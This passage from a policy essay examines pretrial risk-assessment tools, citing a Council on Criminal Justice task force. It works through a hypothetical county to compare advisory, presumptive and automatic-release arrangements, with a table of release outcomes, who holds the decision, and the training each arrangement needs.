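The Council on Criminal Justice, an American policy organisation, has published guidance for agencies that have to make such a choice. In September 2026, its AI task force released *Critical Case Studies*, which applies a framework from March of that year to three hypothetical uses of AI: software that drafts police reports, public defenders' use of general-purpose AI, and tools that classify prisoners. The task force treats an agency's capacity for oversight as one factor that should affect the choice, which is close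 to Green's concern. None of the cases covers a judge reading a risk score, though the prison case comes nearest. They illustrate how an agency might reason and don't test how well any tool performs.

### One county, three arrangements

A hypothetical county has 1,000 defendants a year. Its matrix recommends release without money bail for 700 of them and makes no recommendation for the other 300, whose cases a judge decides alone. If judges had no recommendation for the 700 either, they would release 490 of them without money bail and require it from the other 210. In 30 of those 210 cases, the judge's decision would rest on something important that the tool misses, such as a threat to a witness.

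The county could make the recommendation advisory, require judges to give written reasons for departing from it, or let staff release all 700 without a hearing. The table assumes that advice removes a fifth of the judges' refusals, about the share in Dane County and Kentucky. It also assumes that a presumption with written reasons removes half, but that figure is a guess.

| | Advisory | Presumptive | Automatic release |
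|---|---|---|---|
| Released without money, out of 700 | 532 | 595 | 700 |
| Refusals that remain | 168 | 105 | 0 |
| Orders the arrangement changed | 42 | 105 | 210 |
| Who holds the decision | The judge | The judge, if she can justify a refusal; otherwise the officials who set the threshold | The officials who set the threshold |
| Training still needed | Judges: local error rates, and whose policy the recommendation reflects | Judges: checking the facts, and giving reasons specific to the defendant | Staff: definitions, and checking records |

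With advisory or presumptive recommendations, judges could keep all 30 well-founded refusals, provided they recognise them and, under the presumption, write them down. Automatic release frees all 30 people unless the rule excludes them by charge, as Kentucky's list does for violent offences, but it also frees 180 others who had no good reason to stay in jail or pay.

Automatic release needs the least training for judges and the most for staff, because no judge reviews defendants who score below the cutoff. A clerk who misses a conviction can therefore cause a defendant to be released without a judge seeing the file. If the clerk instead wrongly adds a conviction and the score rises above the cutoff, the defendant goes to a judge, who may catch the mistake.
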